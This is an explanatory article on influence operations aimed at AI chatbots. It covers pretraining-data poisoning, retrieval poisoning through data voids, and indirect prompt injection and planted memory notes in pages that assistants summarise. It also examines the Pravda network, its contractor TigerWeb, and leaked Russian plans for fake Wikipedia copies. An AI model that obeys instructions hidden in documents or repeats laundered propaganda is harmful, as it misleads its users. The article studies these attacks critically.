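# Influence operations that target AI chatbots and assistants

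## What does it mean to aim an influence operation at a chatbot?

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported that a model from the French company Mistral had confirmed the false claim that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in a large cryptocurrency-mining network at state power stations. According to *Дослідження* (2026), an account of the study by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the model relied on an article from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda body that Yevgeny Prigozhin created and the European Union has sanctioned. A user could receive that answer without visiting the foundation's website.

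An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion or political outcomes, usually while hiding who is behind it. Its operators have traditionally written for people, but some now publish text mainly so that AI systems will pick it up and pass it on to their users. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) compares one kind of attack to the way propagandists distribute text in bulk to reach human readers. An attacker can do the same to reach the programs that collect web pages and, through them, language models.

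A large language model (LLM), the system behind a chatbot, learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more text, and many companies have connected such models to web search. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person who once typed a query and read several pages can now ask an assistant, which writes one answer from web sources. This makes chatbots attractive to influence operations, because the user doesn't see the clumsy layout or botched translation that might have put them off the original page. They read the claim in fluent prose, from a product they may already rely on for other things.

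Using AI to write propaganda for people is different from aiming an influence operation at a chatbot. Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, spreads fabricated news largely through CopyCop, a network of websites styled as news outlets. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) analysed texts from the campaign and concluded that models of the Llama 3 family most likely produced them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In both cases, the operators used AI as a writing tool. The two practices overlap when an article written by one model appears in another model's training data or search results, but an operator can do either without the other.

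### Through training

A false sentence that an operator puts on a web page can reach a chatbot's answer by three routes, the slowest of which is training.

A crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, first has to find the page. Some crawlers collect pages for a single developer. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training material and OAI-SearchBot for search results, though it may use one crawl for both purposes if a site allows both crawlers. Other crawlers fill shared archives. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the public archive Common Crawl releases roughly 2 billion pieces of content a month and supplies many models, particularly those from outside the leading laboratories.

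Developers typically remove duplicates and discard pages that look low-quality or harmful. The remaining text is the training corpus, from which the model learns. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, reports a stricter approach, for which the developers knew of no precedent. They excluded domains on blacklists of disinformation sources and applied extra filtering to Russian-language text.

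The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training run. The model predicts the corpus word by word, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct words slightly more probable. A single copy of a sentence usually has little effect on the weights, but many copies can be enough for the model to reproduce the sentence word for word. In fine-tuning, a later and smaller run, the developer shapes how the model answers, which can hide what it learned in pretraining.

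DFRLab traced a real article along this path. In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article promoting a false story about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. The researchers gave the article's opening to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without conversational fine-tuning that Meta released in July 2024 and whose training text ends in December 2023. The model completed the article almost word for word.

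Other texts fell out along the way. Many pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media under other names, display their articles only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler runs no scripts, so it saved empty shells. Nearly 10,000 pages of Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger, did reach the archive, yet DFRLab could not get the Llama model to reproduce them. (The test detects only close recall, so a weaker influence on the model's treatment of a subject would escape it.)

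An operator taking this route therefore needs text that crawlers can reach and save, preferably in many copies, and that can pass filters whose rules developers seldom publish in full. The operator doesn't need to own a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines comment sections and similar public spaces, where attackers can use automated posts to place their text on other people's pages.

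If the text gets into a model's training data, its effect can last as long as the model stays in use. A developer can fine-tune the model again or filter its answers, so DFRLab's claim that a full retrain is the only fix seems a little too strong. But these measures may suppress what the model learned without removing it. A later model can also learn the same text from an archive, even if the original site has gone offline.

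An operation that works through training data is hard to trace, because an answer that comes from a model's weights doesn't reliably show its source. An investigator can search public archives for the planted page and try to get a model with public weights to reproduce its text. For most commercial chatbots, outsiders can't inspect the training data or the weights.

### Through retrieval

Retrieval is the step in which a chatbot searches the web or a document store and reads the results before it answers. A search-connected chatbot turns the user's question into queries, receives a ranked list of pages and adds text from some of them to the prompt, the text the model works from. The model is not retrained. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The answer often includes citations, which link to the pages it is supposedly based on. Retrieval poisoning means placing text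 where that search will find it, so that it shapes the answer. Demos uses "RAG poisoning" for false material on credible-looking sites.

To influence a chatbot that searches the web, the operator must control a page that the search service has indexed and that ranks well for the question. If the question is about a major news event, that page must compete with large newspapers and reference sites. Ranking well for an obscure question may take very little effort because of a weakness that researchers described years before chatbots could search.

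Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018 for a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that poor sources fill the search results. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* recounts that he and the researcher danah boyd had noticed manipulators building clusters of content around new terms instead of steering people to a single website.

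Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly automatically generated entries from weather, property and directory services. Hardly anyone searched for the name. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone could reach the first page relatively easily by making a new website and doing a small amount of search engine optimisation. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led a user to the second page, so being on the first page mattered a great deal.

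A void can also open suddenly. After the church shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people searched for a town that few had looked up before. Manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to link the town and the gunman to "Antifa", and within hours they influenced the first page of results. Golebiewski and boyd distinguish these breaking-news voids from voids around loaded phrases that manipulators cultivate over time, and from results that reflect prejudice in society without anyone exploiting them.

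Their evidence was about search engines and the people who use them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, extend the idea to search-connected chatbots, reasoning that a model without authoritative material to draw on will use whatever the search returns. A Global Disinformation Index brief, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), adds that adversaries can create these gaps as well as exploit them. For example, if someone invents an event, the only pages about it will at first be their own.

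Poisoned retrieval can take effect within hours or days of publication, and it lasts until the page becomes unavailable or something better displaces it. DFRLab points out that the chatbot's provider can end it sooner by blocking the domain, without changing the model. The operator can then move the text to another address. Golebiewski and boyd similarly argued that, in search engines, new malicious content can easily replace what a company removes if nobody supplies good material on the subject.

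Citations seem to make this route easier to investigate than training, but they can be unreliable. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that a chatbot may cite a page that merely cites the original, invent a source, or attribute made-up material to a real one. An operation can exploit this weakness by laundering a claim, which means passing it through intermediaries such as a wiki, a fake institute or a news site until its origin is hidden. The chatbot's link then leads to the last intermediary. Search results also change from day to day, so an investigator who did not save the answer and the cited page may be unable to reconstruct either.

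### Through summaries and memory

Sometimes a user gives the assistant a particular document to process by asking for a summary of an open article, pasting in a link or uploading a file. *From Googlebot to GPTBot*, an overview of crawlers by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, lists a separate agent, ChatGPT-User, for visits that arise from a user's interaction with ChatGPT.

Search ranking hardly matters in this situation, but the operator has to control at least part of the document, and the user has to open it. A slanted article may produce a slanted summary. The document may also carry an indirect prompt injection, which consists of instructions hidden in a page, file or link that an assistant reads and may obey as if its user had given them. This can work because the user's request and the contents of the page both reach the model as text, and the model can mistake a command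 in the page for part of its task.

The effect would normally end with the conversation, but assistant memory can prolong it. Many assistants keep notes about a user and use them in later conversations. A planted note, for example that the user trusts a certain outlet, could affect answers weeks later, until somebody deletes it. The hidden text may still be in the page's code, and the user may find the note in the assistant's settings. An outside researcher who asks the same chatbot the same question would probably notice nothing, because the change affects only one account.

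### The term "LLM grooming"

The phrase dates from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, published on 26 February 2025 by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington organisation that studies disinformation. The paper examines the Pravda network, a group of automated sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The organisation judged that the network's most likely audience was the crawlers behind search engines and the programs that gather text for LLMs.

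Commercial website owners also tailor content to automated systems. They have used search engine optimisation since the 1990s, and now use generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing content so that AI answers mention or favour it. The American Sunlight Project distinguished LLM grooming from these practices by its malign intent, the wish to make AI systems reproduce a particular narrative or worldview. Calling a campaign LLM grooming is therefore a claim about the publisher's purpose, and the term can apply even if the campaign fails. The organisation also listed two other possible motives, which could operate at the same time: to saturate the web so that more people come across the material, and to make claims more believable by showing them to people in several apparently separate places.

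The original report focused on training data, but usage soon became looser. On 6 March 2025 Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, described the same network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* then attributed NewsGuard's findings to training data, though a test of chatbots' answers cannot by itself show that training data is the source. By November 2025 UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, was using "AI grooming" and "data poisoning" as synonyms and applying them to search-integrated models as well.

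Confusing training with retrieval causes practical problems, because blocking a domain stops retrieval from it but does not affect text that a model has already learned. It is clearer to keep "data poisoning" for text that someone places in training data to change a model's later behaviour, and "LLM grooming" for mass publication intended to change what LLMs say, whether through training or retrieval. A data void is a lack of reliable information on a subject, and the term does not imply that anyone caused it. Researchers disagree about whether grooming or data voids better explain the propaganda in chatbots' answers, although an operator may well groom a chatbot by filling a void.

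### Intent, presence and effect

The Mistral answer does not show whether the Foundation to Battle Injustice wrote its article with chatbots in mind. The foundation has every reason to want human readers too, and a search-connected chatbot can find an article that nobody meant for it. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, ideally plans, contracts or the operators' own statements, and otherwise the way they build their sites. The American Sunlight Project's *NEW REPORT* (2025), an article that accompanied its study, acknowledged this uncertainty when it warned that chatbots might repeat the Pravda network's content "regardless of the network's intent".

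Demos did show presence, meaning that the false claim appeared in an answer and the model endorsed it. Presence comes in degrees, since a chatbot can cite a propaganda site to rebut it, repeat its claim without naming it, or cite it for something true. Even frequent presence does not prove that a campaign targeted chatbots. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the vote, and most of the citations went to overt Russian state media and institutions, so the researchers attributed the difference mainly to how the assistants select sources. The flat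 trend is some evidence against a campaign aimed at chatbots, but it is not decisive, because an operation that publishes all year may not publish more before an election.

Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, an analysis of the NATO centre's study, notes that the study did not demonstrate any change in voters' opinions. To show one, researchers would have to establish that real users received false answers and believed or acted on them, and compare those users with similar people who had not seen the answers. Audits, which put a fixed set of questions to deployed chatbots and code the answers, cannot show this. Their questions come from researchers, so even a high rate of false answers does not show how many ordinary users ask anything similar.

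## What is the Pravda network, and is it built for machines?

The Pravda network is the best-documented example of suspected LLM grooming. Investigators know a good deal about its sites and the man who built them but far less about who pays for the work, so the claim that it publishes for machines rests largely on how the sites look and how few people visit them.

### From local news portals to Pravda

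VIGINUM, the French state service that detects foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Its investigators started from one site aimed at France and found at least 192 more on the same infrastructure. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 147 older portals named after Russian and Ukrainian places, the earliest dating from March 2013. Many of them carry fairly harmless news about sport, festivals and local institutions, mixed with political items from Russian state sources. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites between April and December 2022. These sites concentrated on the war and were mostly for Russian speakers in Ukraine.

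The network first used the name Pravda, Russian for "truth", in June 2023, on five sites for readers in France, Poland, Spain, the German-speaking countries, and Britain and the United States. The sites shared one server in Russia. The network has no connection with the Russian news outlets called Pravda.

The network kept expanding after the French report exposed it. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) confirmed significant growth within a few weeks. When the American Sunlight Project published its study a year later, the Pravda part of the network had 97 sites at 182 web addresses and also targeted Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North America. Some sites covered a language, an organisation such as NATO or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron. A Syrian site appeared shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell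 in December 2024.

Counts of the network's sites vary because researchers differ in which sites they include. VIGINUM's count of 193 includes the old local portals, some of them defunct. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites in March 2025, about 40 of them in Russian and using the names of Ukrainian regions, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

### How one post becomes many pages

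The network produces no original reporting. Its software copies text and video from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and the websites of local institutions. The operators choose the sources for each site. VIGINUM found that the French site copied from some Telegram channels that had very few subscribers and were only months old when the site launched, which suggests that someone had searched for them deliberately.

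The software then translates the item and publishes it, with the source at the foot of the page. Nobody seems to check the result. One French article called the then foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column", and a Chinese article on the site for Taiwan spelled BRICS as "BRIKS", a transliteration of the Russian. VIGINUM took such errors and videos that still had Cyrillic titles as signs of a Russian-speaking operator.

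Most of the sites now also have a language menu, which multiplies the copies. The American Sunlight Project switched the North Korean and Syrian sites to English and found identical articles at different addresses. A crawler that visits both will save the same article twice. The network also posts its articles automatically on Telegram, X and the Russian social network VK. VIGINUM found that the French Telegram channel posted at every hour of the day and never more than nine times in an hour.

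On 31 August 2023, a YouTube channel created that day posted footage of a supposed gathering of pro-Russian French "patriots" near the Eiffel Tower. It drew fewer than 800 views. Several French-language Telegram channels reposted it, and the French Pravda site copied it from one of them, turning it into a news article with a source that readers could look up. According to part two of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), automated X accounts tied to the Doppelgänger operation later promoted six Pravda articles, including this one.

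### Links from Wikipedia and other websites

Search engines rank a page partly by the links it gets from other sites, so the network benefits when an outside site cites its articles. VIGINUM noticed an early case on French Wikipedia. A day after the article on the American-led naval operation in the Red Sea appeared in December 2023, an editor added two Pravda pages as sources, both copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

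DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst later searched Wikipedia systematically. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, spread over 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths of the links were on Russian (922) or Ukrainian (580) pages. That distribution makes it seem less likely that a coordinated campaign planted most of them. An editor who needed a source for an event in a provincial town could easily have found one of the old local portals. The researchers also found Pravda links in X's Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. Contributors used the links both to debunk pro-Kremlin claims and to support them.

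*Link by link* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, identified 919 sites outside the network that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. On 81% of these pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as credible. Another 11% mentioned its Russian origin without connecting it to an influence operation, and only 3% explained what the network was. On the remaining 5%, the link was peripheral, such as in a comment section. More than three-quarters of the sites mainly published commentary, but The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes were among the outlets that treated a Pravda link as legitimate.

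ISD points out that a search engine can count a link as a sign of trust even if the linking page refutes the claim it links to. ISD did not measure how much the links raised Pravda pages in search results, and called for research on that. Wikipedia links probably help Pravda's search ranking less than their number suggests, because Wikipedia tags its outgoing links to discourage search engines from counting them. They can still bring readers and crawlers to Pravda pages, or persuade a journalist that the site is a usable source.

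### How much does it publish?

Accounts of the network usually repeat the figure of 3.6 million articles a year, which is an extrapolation. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in a 48-hour period in January or February 2025. The ten averaged 213.4 articles. The project scaled this up to 20,273 articles per 48 hours for the whole network, or about 10,000 a day, and then to a yearly total. (Multiplying the average by 97 gives about 20,700; the published figure corresponds to 95 sites.) According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, NewsGuard then presented 3.6 million as the network's output for 2024.

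A sample of ten sites leaves a wide margin of error. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, while the site for Guinea-Bissau supplied three. The project thought its estimate was too low because the sample left out some of the busiest sites. The site for the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

This helps explain why reported rates for 2024 don't agree. A total of 3.6 million articles implies nearly 10,000 a day, but another reported average for 2024 is 6,000 a day, or about 2.2 million for the year. The lower figure fits better with ISD's total of 5.8 million articles since the network's launch, published in November 2025. If the network put out even 10,000 articles a day from January 2025 until then, it produced about 3.2 million in that time, which leaves 2.6 million for all earlier years. This estimate is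 rough, since the counts may not cover the same sites or end on the same day, but it suggests that 3.6 million describes the pace at the start of 2025 and overstates the output of 2024. The pace then seems to have risen further, reportedly to as many as 23,000 articles a day in May 2025.

The output also follows Russian political interests. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, which introduced a public dashboard for tracking the sites, counted 3.7 million articles in total, including 394,400 for France, 376,700 for Germany, 270,300 for Ukraine, 244,700 for Moldova and 228,900 for Serbia. The Ukrainian figure excludes the separate sites for individual cities. Moldova, despite its small size, received almost as many articles as the main Ukrainian site.

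The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports on a more recent analysis of hundreds of thousands of articles on the network's German site by Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR. The site had published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023, or roughly 730 a day over three years, but in June 2026 it averaged about 100 a day. Telegram channels made up 80% of its sources. Some belonged to state media such as RT, and others to accounts with names like "Lame Duck".

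That is a steep fall, but it may be limited to Germany. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (April 2026) describes a network that still saturates the European Union with material from sanctioned Russian outlets. In one example from February, more than twenty websites carried the same false story. In August 2026, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation and the private intelligence company Molfar concluded that the network was still adding countries and languages. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, they linked more than 150 sites in over 80 languages to the same contractor.

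### Yevgeny Shevchenko and TigerWeb

That contractor is TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. VIGINUM found its logo in archived copies of the old local portals, beside the Russian words for "development and technical support". Even older copies listed the email address of Yevgeny Shevchenko, the company's head. TigerWeb's public project list includes restaurants, sports businesses and clinics but none of the news portals, and somebody later removed the logo from the portals.

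Shevchenko was born in Simferopol in 1988, according to Centrum.cz's summary of a biography by the EK StratCom Centre, a group of exiled Russian professionals who advise Western governments. He was building news sites by 2013. From March 2015 to March 2016 he was a project manager at Krymtechnologii, an IT enterprise under the occupation authorities' information ministry. Krymtechnologii's products included a website that glorified Russia's annexation of Crimea. VIGINUM dates TigerWeb to 2015, while the EK StratCom Centre says it was formally registered in 2019. The company's website named someone called Denis as its founder, and VIGINUM identified him as Shevchenko's brother.

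Little is publicly known about Shevchenko's income. The EK StratCom Centre reports a one-off payment of 75,200 roubles from Krymtechnologii in 2018, and another of 1.3 million roubles, then roughly 20,000 dollars, from the Russian search company Yandex in 2019. Yandex sells web advertising, so the larger payment could be advertising revenue from his portals, or a fee for something else. Both payments came years before the first Pravda site, and neither shows who has financed the network.

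VIGINUM suspected that TigerWeb works for an unidentified client. It saw similarities with Inforos, a network of websites that the United States government attributes to the GRU, Russian military intelligence. The Pravda sites drew on some Inforos-linked material, and both networks registered few new sites between the end of 2013 and the end of 2018. VIGINUM said it could not confirm a direct link, and the second similarity is weak evidence because Shevchenko spent a year at Krymtechnologii during that period. The European Union sanctioned Shevchenko and TigerWeb on 15 July 2025, and Moldova followed on 25 August. The Ukrainian investigators found that TigerWeb has remained operationally connected to the Pravda network.

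### Are machines the intended readers?

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the operators of Pravda probably had automated readers in mind, because of the sites' poor usability, small audience and mass duplication. The sites had no search function, photographs overlapped, and scrolling often failed. The site for the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels that the project checked had eight subscribers or fewer. Russian propagandists know how to build a pleasant website, as RT's shows, and have spent heavily elsewhere to win human audiences, but the operators of Pravda made little effort to keep readers. The project also thought the timing suggestive, since the first Pravda address dates from February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

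The timing is the weakest part of the case that the network was built for machines. Shevchenko was already running portals of this type, and registering them in bulk, a decade before ChatGPT. VIGINUM records 25 new sites on one day in December 2013, each registered less than three minutes after the last. The operators began creating the 2022 sites, which have nearly the same layout as the Pravda ones, seven months before ChatGPT's release. They did not invent the method for language models, though they may have later seen a new use for it.

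Plain automation also explains the clumsiness. A small company that copies one template across dozens of sites and lets software translate everything will get misplaced pictures and absurd sentences unless it pays somebody to fix them. The lack of readers is also ambiguous, because an operation can want an audience and fail to find one. The American site was also new and particularly unpopular. The five original Pravda sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, and the Spanish one had 55,000. These numbers are small for a national news site, but hardly consistent with sites that only crawlers see.

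Duplication looks like stronger evidence that the network is built for machines, because it serves no obvious purpose for a person who reads one site in one language. But developers typically remove duplicates from training data, so it is a questionable way to reach a model. The American Sunlight Project acknowledged that it didn't know whether developers would filter these duplicates. Translations may survive a filter that catches exact copies, but adding a language menu to every site takes very little effort, and an operator might do it without considering how models learn.

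Search traffic explains more of the design. TigerWeb sells search engine optimisation and boasts of lifting sites to the top of Google and Yandex. When VIGINUM tried broad queries such as "France Ukraine", the French Pravda site was not among the first results, but it came top for narrow queries about current events, where there is less competition. Publishing many pages on every passing story is a sensible way to appear in such searches. The American Sunlight Project's "automated" audience included search engines' crawlers, so part of the disagreement is over words. A site built for Google's crawler is built for a machine, but its operator ultimately wants to reach the person who typed the query. Once chatbots began to search the web, the same pages could reach chatbot users with no further work.

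Another motive is to get around sanctions. The EU has banned RT and other state outlets, but Europeans can read copies of their content on Pravda sites. According to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), the network reposts and translates content to reach a wider audience and circumvent the restrictions.

Advertising income can't explain much about why the network exists. Clinical Trials Arena cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation into half a dozen other Russian sites that ran adverts delivered by Yandex. Those sites drew more than 420 million visits in a month and could have been making tens of millions of dollars a year. The five Pravda sites drew about 154,000 visits in total in November 2023. If they carried adverts at the same rates, they would have earned perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 dollars a year, which might pay for servers but is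 too little to justify opening a site for South Sudan.

If TigerWeb has a client that rewards it for the number of sites, languages or articles, the company has good reason to produce them cheaply and little reason to care who reads them. This would explain oddities that LLM grooming does not, such as a Basque site on which the American Sunlight Project found nothing specific to the Basque Country. But this is a guess, since published investigations have not revealed a contract between TigerWeb and a client.

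Some researchers are more confident than this evidence allows. DFRLab wrote in April 2026 that the network is "almost certainly" intended to shape the responses of certain language models. DFRLab's discovery of Pravda pages in Common Crawl is important, but a crawler collects pages regardless of why they were written. Bews likewise concluded that the German articles are primarily for chatbots. The reliance on Telegram and the translation errors she found fit a neglected automatic feed equally well, and a drop to 100 articles a day is hard to reconcile with a plan that depends on volume.

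Tests of chatbots don't settle the matter either, and their results vary widely. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's narratives a third of the time. In NDR's test, chatbots named the network as a source in only two of 30 queries. Defence24 notes that 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile-state sources in the NATO centre's election study led to Pravda.

Some signs suggest that people are at least part of the audience. The Doppelgänger accounts promoted Pravda articles on X, where the likeliest readers were human, although VIGINUM did not establish that TigerWeb or its client arranged this. Kateryna Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media, found that the German site now asks readers to subscribe to its channel on Max, a Russian messaging app. Chatbots also send people to the sites. According to a web-traffic analysis cited by Ukraine's Channel 24,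 almost 10% of referrals to the main Pravda site in the last quarter of 2025 came from Anthropic's Claude.

Most likely, TigerWeb adapted an old, cheap publishing system to a new war, relying mainly on search engines to reach readers, and chatbots became an additional target or just a lucky by-product. The operators may well have had chatbots in mind by 2025, when newspapers around the world were describing the network as aimed at them. Establishing whether chatbots were a deliberate target would take evidence from inside the operation, like the evidence German journalists obtained about a different project. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) reports that, according to leaked documents, an organisation working for the Kremlin is already building a fake German-language Wikipedia so that ChatGPT and similar services will draw on it.

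## What do leaked plans, contracts and operators' own words show?

The fake German Wikipedia appears in files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned for its part in Kremlin disinformation. For a June Bloomberg News report, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 of these files, dated from May 2023 to April 2026. The files outline a set of websites that would pass for reference works, news outlets and research institutes. The SDA hoped to use them to influence both search results and chatbots' answers. The files provide direct evidence of intent, which is missing for the Pravda network. It is less clear how much the SDA built.

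### Project 2026

Hackers apparently obtained the files. Most have no SDA logo and many have no named author. In *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) therefore caution that a given document may have come from the SDA, the Russian presidential administration or somewhere else. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine. Thomas Rid, a disinformation researcher at Johns Hopkins University, also assumes they are genuine, according to *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, osna.fm's summary of reporting by the German news portal T-Online.

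The best evidence that the leak is authentic comes from historical domain records. Screenshots in the leak show a system for managing 42 websites. Bloomberg used the records to confirm that these sites had existed, almost all of them at one Russian server address that also appears in the files. Such records are harder to fake than a planning document because other companies keep them.

One file, "Projects 2026", lists eight projects. In the Khodorkovsky blog's English translation, *Projects 2026*, two of them are "self-populating knowledge bases", one for Germany and one for Armenia. These are copies of Wikipedia that the operators would gradually alter. For Germany, the SDA had launched servers and was still collecting text, with more than 200,000 pages already in its database. Each month, staff would edit 100 articles, make 100 illustrations and promote edited articles in search engines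 200 times through "behavioral factors". In Russian search marketing, that term usually means faking clicks and visits so that a page looks popular. The last target is "training" six AI platforms on the edited articles, "500 per month".

At that rate the operators would alter 1,200 articles a year, or 0.6% of the collection, and leave the rest as ordinary encyclopedia text. That would help them, because thousands of accurate articles on subjects such as rivers and composers would make the site look trustworthy.

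The file contains no definition of "training". Only a developer can change the weights of a model like ChatGPT, so the SDA can't have meant training in the ordinary sense. Perhaps its staff would give the articles to chatbots, ask questions about them and rate the answers, 500 times a month. Some developers learn from users' feedback, but a few hundred conversations would probably have little effect. The word may instead be loose jargon for putting pages where AI crawlers will find them. The author may also have chosen it to impress an official.

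This vagueness has led to some inflated accounts. Bloomberg reported a goal of training six platforms a month, though six seems to be the total number of platforms. osna.fm's summary took the figure of 500 to mean articles that staff would edit by hand, which is five times the file's figure for editing. The Armenian database held more than 50,000 pages, but JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* gave the goal as 50,000 websites, and Media.am described the pages as already edited.

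The Armenian project seems to have got further than the German one. Armenia held a parliamentary election on 7 June 2026. A proposal with a metadata date of 14 April called for a copy of Wikipedia that would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. Staff would track which pages drew the most readers and insert their own narratives into them. The site would use servers in Turkey to hide the Russian role. The target was 5,000 visitors a day within three months, a deadline that fell after the election.

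Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, called Spyurk, Sevan and Khachkar. They were registered in January and filled with pages from the Russian-language Wikipedia. The page on the Armenian diaspora lacked the original's references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. Spyurk's hosting company had an office in Turkey, as the proposal required. The sites' internet provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after a decisive election win by Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the main target of the SDA's Armenian campaigns.

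Other sites had already begun to mention Spyurk. SNG-Media, a group of news outlets for former Soviet countries, credited Spyurk for pictures that were available on Wikipedia, Shutterstock or social media. The credits may have been meant to make a new site look established. SNG-Media is officially a separate company from the SDA, but *Noise Without Effect* (Marinier and Châtelet, 2026) links the two through business registers and a shared server address. SNG-Media holds a stake in Caspian 2030, an organisation that the British government sanctioned in May 2026 as "a new SDA vehicle".

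Marinier and Châtelet also identified 56 fake news sites that Storm-1516 aimed at Armenia. Between November 2025 and late May 2026, these sites published 37,370 articles, about 95% of them duplicates. As with the Pravda sites, the duplication alone doesn't show whom the operators wanted to reach, and Storm-1516 accounts were also spreading such stories on X.

At least one of the fake think tanks, the World Center for Strategic Studies, exists. Like the International Burke Institute, it presents itself as a body of experts, but its analyses have no named authors. It rewrites work from established journals to emphasise Kremlin talking points. The SDA planned German, French and Spanish versions of the Center. One of its lead articles summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and added a conclusion that the paper did not draw, that Europe faced a political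 and economic crisis. If a chatbot cited this article, it would look to the user like independent research.

Bloomberg confirmed the 42 managed websites, the three Armenian copies and the English-language think tank. The German encyclopedia appears only in the files, which don't name its sites. Deutschlandfunk's statement that the work is already under way is based on the same documents. Bloomberg did not report any chatbot answer that drew on these sites.

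### What a contractor tells its client

The SDA works for the presidential administration, which controls its budget. In the leaked chats, Sofia Zakharova, an official in the administration, handles funding and approvals under the alias "Kristin Kiler". In July 2024 she was waiting for approval from "SVK", probably Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff. The SDA's staff write their reports for the officials who decide whether a project continues, so they have a reason to make the results look good.

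The targets in "Projects 2026" suit this relationship because they are numbers of articles, pictures, posts and promotions, which a diligent office can always deliver. The files that JAMnews describes list chatbot answers favourable to the Kremlin as the goal, but no target for the two encyclopedias concerns what a chatbot answers.

The SDA's case studies also give it generous credit. According to one of them, a fabricated story that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought his mother two apartments in Dubai's Burj Khalifa received 86 million views, 10 million of them through 19 "project contractors". A false story about a villa that Pashinyan had supposedly bought in France received 10.6 million views, 2 million of them through 17 contractors. In both cases more than four-fifths of the views came from elsewhere, yet the SDA presented the total as its own achievement. View counts are also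 a weak measure of persuasion, since they include people who scrolled past the story or didn't believe it.

The SDA also treated press coverage as success. Its report on the pigs' heads that operatives left outside Paris mosques in September 2025 ends with a long list of news articles about the attack. For the website Lawfare, Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024) discussed an earlier SDA leak and Rid's article about it, "The Lies Russia Tells Itself".

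Some of the dates also don't quite fit. "Projects 2026" describes the English think-tank site as launched. Laine and colleagues found that the site in the leaked screenshot was registered on 30 March 2026, but Bloomberg dates the planning document for the German encyclopedia to 15 January. If that document is the same list, the SDA described the site as launched ten weeks before its address was registered. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a later version of the file or a change of address.

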